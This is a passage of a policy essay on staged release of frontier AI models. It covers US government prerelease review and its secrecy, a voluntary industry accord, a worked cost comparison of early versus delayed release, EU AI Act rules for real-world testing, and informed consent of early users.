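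On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request, and shared the partners' details with the authorities. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reports that OpenAI called this a short-term step that it did not want to become permanent. The company objected that such a process would keep the models from developers, businesses and security professionals who could benefit from them. Altman thought extensive safety testing was reasonable but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

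Altman's objection is fair, especially since the order set no criteria. But someone has to choose the customers in any restricted stage, and the usual alternative is the company, which has commercial reasons to favour some over others. Published criteria would help in either case.

The Cato Institute criticised the process because nobody outside it knew what had made these models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. The think tank dislikes FDA-style approval, but it considers this informal process worse in some ways. A statutory regulator has to give reasons, and a company can appeal. Here Anthropic had to negotiate in private, and the public learned of the reported fault from the press.

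This criticism is convincing. A written gate needs acceptance criteria, and the public never saw any for Fable 5. The model came back with new guardrails and passed more requests to weaker models. It may well have been safer, but outsiders cannot tell whether the changes fixed the fault Amazon had reported.

### An unpublished framework and a voluntary accord

On 3 August an official confirmed that the administration's framework was finished but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In September the text was still secret. Neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or say whether one had taken place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra and called the process "productive".

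Secrecy also puts small developers at a disadvantage, because they can't prepare for a test that only their larger rivals have read about. A coalition from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and Stan (2026) adds in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. It makes sense to keep some test questions secret, since a developer could train its model to pass them, but this doesn't justify hiding the list of risks, the procedure or the right of appeal. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered.

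On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a separate accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. At a meeting on 3 December they agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

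An auditor who reports to the board could make a company more honest in deciding when to widen access, but the company still makes the decision. The government has little capacity to check the evaluation results. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the federal centre for testing AI had $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and had stopped publishing its research. Its staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials. Supporters hope this will bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear political pressure on its findings.

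The government could still block a company's product. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, expected the government to use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". A company could therefore have its product blocked without knowing which standard it failed. This gives it a strong reason to stay on good terms with officials, but much less reason to run better tests than it would have if a veto were tied to published evidence.

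Rasser and the Cato Institute want Congress to set the rules by statute. Rasser proposes a security review agency with graduated remedies, so that officials could respond to a fault without shutting down a whole model. In response to the fear that industry would capture such an agency, he points to June, when one company's unverified claim led to the shutdown of another's models. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs after the November elections. But he thinks it will be hard to reach the 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House needed to override a presidential veto.

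### The cost of waiting and the cost of early release

Suppose a good symptom chatbot would prevent serious harm to 10 people a month by sending them to a doctor sooner. A faulty one would seriously harm 40 people a month, and the company would take six months to notice and withdraw it. A three-month trial would reveal any fault.

If the chatbot is good, waiting for the trial costs 30 people the help they needed. If it is faulty, releasing it immediately harms 240. With p as the probability of a fault, the two expected costs are equal when

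30(1 − p) = 240p

which gives p = 1/9, or about 11%. If a fault is more likely than that, the company should wait. If the company could detect a fault and withdraw the chatbot in about a week, early release would harm only about ten people, and waiting would make sense only if the probability of a fault were above 75%. Good monitoring and rollback can therefore do more to justify an early release than optimism about the system. For harm that nobody can reverse, such as the publication of a dangerous model's weights, the calculation moves sharply the other way.

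The numbers also depend on who estimates them, because neither officials nor companies are neutral. If officials approve a dangerous system, reporters can interview the victims, but nobody can identify the people whom a delayed system would have helped. Officials therefore have a reason to move too slowly. A company has a reason to move too fast, because it loses revenue with every week of delay and may never pay for much of the harm.

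In cybersecurity, delay can also help attackers. If defenders get access only after a full 30-day government review, they lose a twelfth to a sixth of the 6-to-12-month lead that Anthropic expected them to have. The June order put the review before the release to trusted partners, so the first people it delays are those who are supposed to repair the flaws. The government could avoid most of this loss by letting a few vetted defenders start work during the review.

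Phased release still has support among software companies. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) quotes Victoria Espinel, head of an industry group, who welcomed the order because a phased approach would put critical infrastructure and repairs first. A 30-day wait is a small burden if reviewers find a serious fault in that time. The 18-day shutdown of Fable 5 was shorter but probably more disruptive, because customers had built the model into their work and had no warning.

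### Testing on people under EU law

The EU has detailed rules for one kind of early stage. Under Articles 60 and 61 of its AI Act, a company may test certain *high-risk* systems on people in real conditions before it sells them. These are systems for listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and sorting emergency patients. The company has to meet several conditions:

- It sends a testing plan to a national authority and gets approval. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules this out.
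- The test lasts no longer than it needs to, and at most six months. The company can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority and explains why.
- Each participant gives informed consent beforehand. The company must explain the purpose of the test, its expected length, any likely inconvenience, and how to ask it to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.
- Qualified people oversee the test, and they must be able to reverse or ignore whatever the system recommends.
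- After a serious incident, the company reports it and reduces the danger immediately, or else suspends or ends the test.

Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and can have their personal data deleted. Police may test a system without consent if asking for consent would make the test impossible and the test does not harm the people involved.

This is close to a written condition for widening access, with a stopping rule. A year is long enough to find out whether a hiring tool works in an ordinary office, but too short to study slow changes in habits.

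The rules are also narrower than they seem. A symptom chatbot would usually come under separate EU rules on clinical investigations of medical devices. A frontier model does not count as high-risk just because it is capable. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, but they don't need permission to release the models.

The main duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply in August 2026, have also been delayed. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Until the duties apply, a company can sell a hiring tool without meeting them, so it has little reason to go through an approved test first. Even afterwards, companies will check most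 of the listed systems themselves before selling them, so a company may need an official's approval to try a tool on 50 applicants but not to sell it to employers across Europe.

### What early users agree to

Getting consent is fairly simple in the first stage of the symptom chatbot's trial. Fifty adults volunteer, a nurse explains the risks, and anyone can stop. It gets harder as the stages widen, because fewer people know they are taking part in a test.

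Clicking "I agree" on a service's ordinary terms is poor evidence of consent to an experiment. Many people don't read the terms, and those who do may not learn which version of the service they have been given or what the company hopes to find out. A company doesn't need a signed form to try a new button colour, but if it wants to know whether its chatbot delays treatment for strokes, it should tell users plainly that it is studying this.

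A notice to the next group of patients can't describe a harm that nobody has discovered, but it can state how large the risk might still be. After the pilot of 500 patients, it could say, "500 people have used this service and none came to serious harm. The true risk could still be as high as 6 in 1,000." That upper limit comes from the rule of three (3 divided by 500), and most people could understand the statement.

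Consent also has to be voluntary. Alan and OpenAI both gave new systems to employees first, and an employee may not feel free to refuse a manager's request. A job applicant who declines to let a new tool read her application may worry that the employer will hold it against her. Patients are free to withdraw from a trial only if the clinic keeps its phone line open, because otherwise leaving would mean going without advice.

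Some of the people at risk never use the system. The owners of Hugging Face did not agree to take part in OpenAI's test. Patients who wait longer in an emergency queue have not consented either, and no company could get consent from everyone who might one day need an ambulance. Van de Poel's conditions for social experiments address this by requiring approval from a democratically legitimate body, as well as informing participants. For the symptom chatbot, a public health authority could give that approval in stage 4, when whole regions begin to bear the risk. It should publish its reasons, since the people it speaks for could not refuse.
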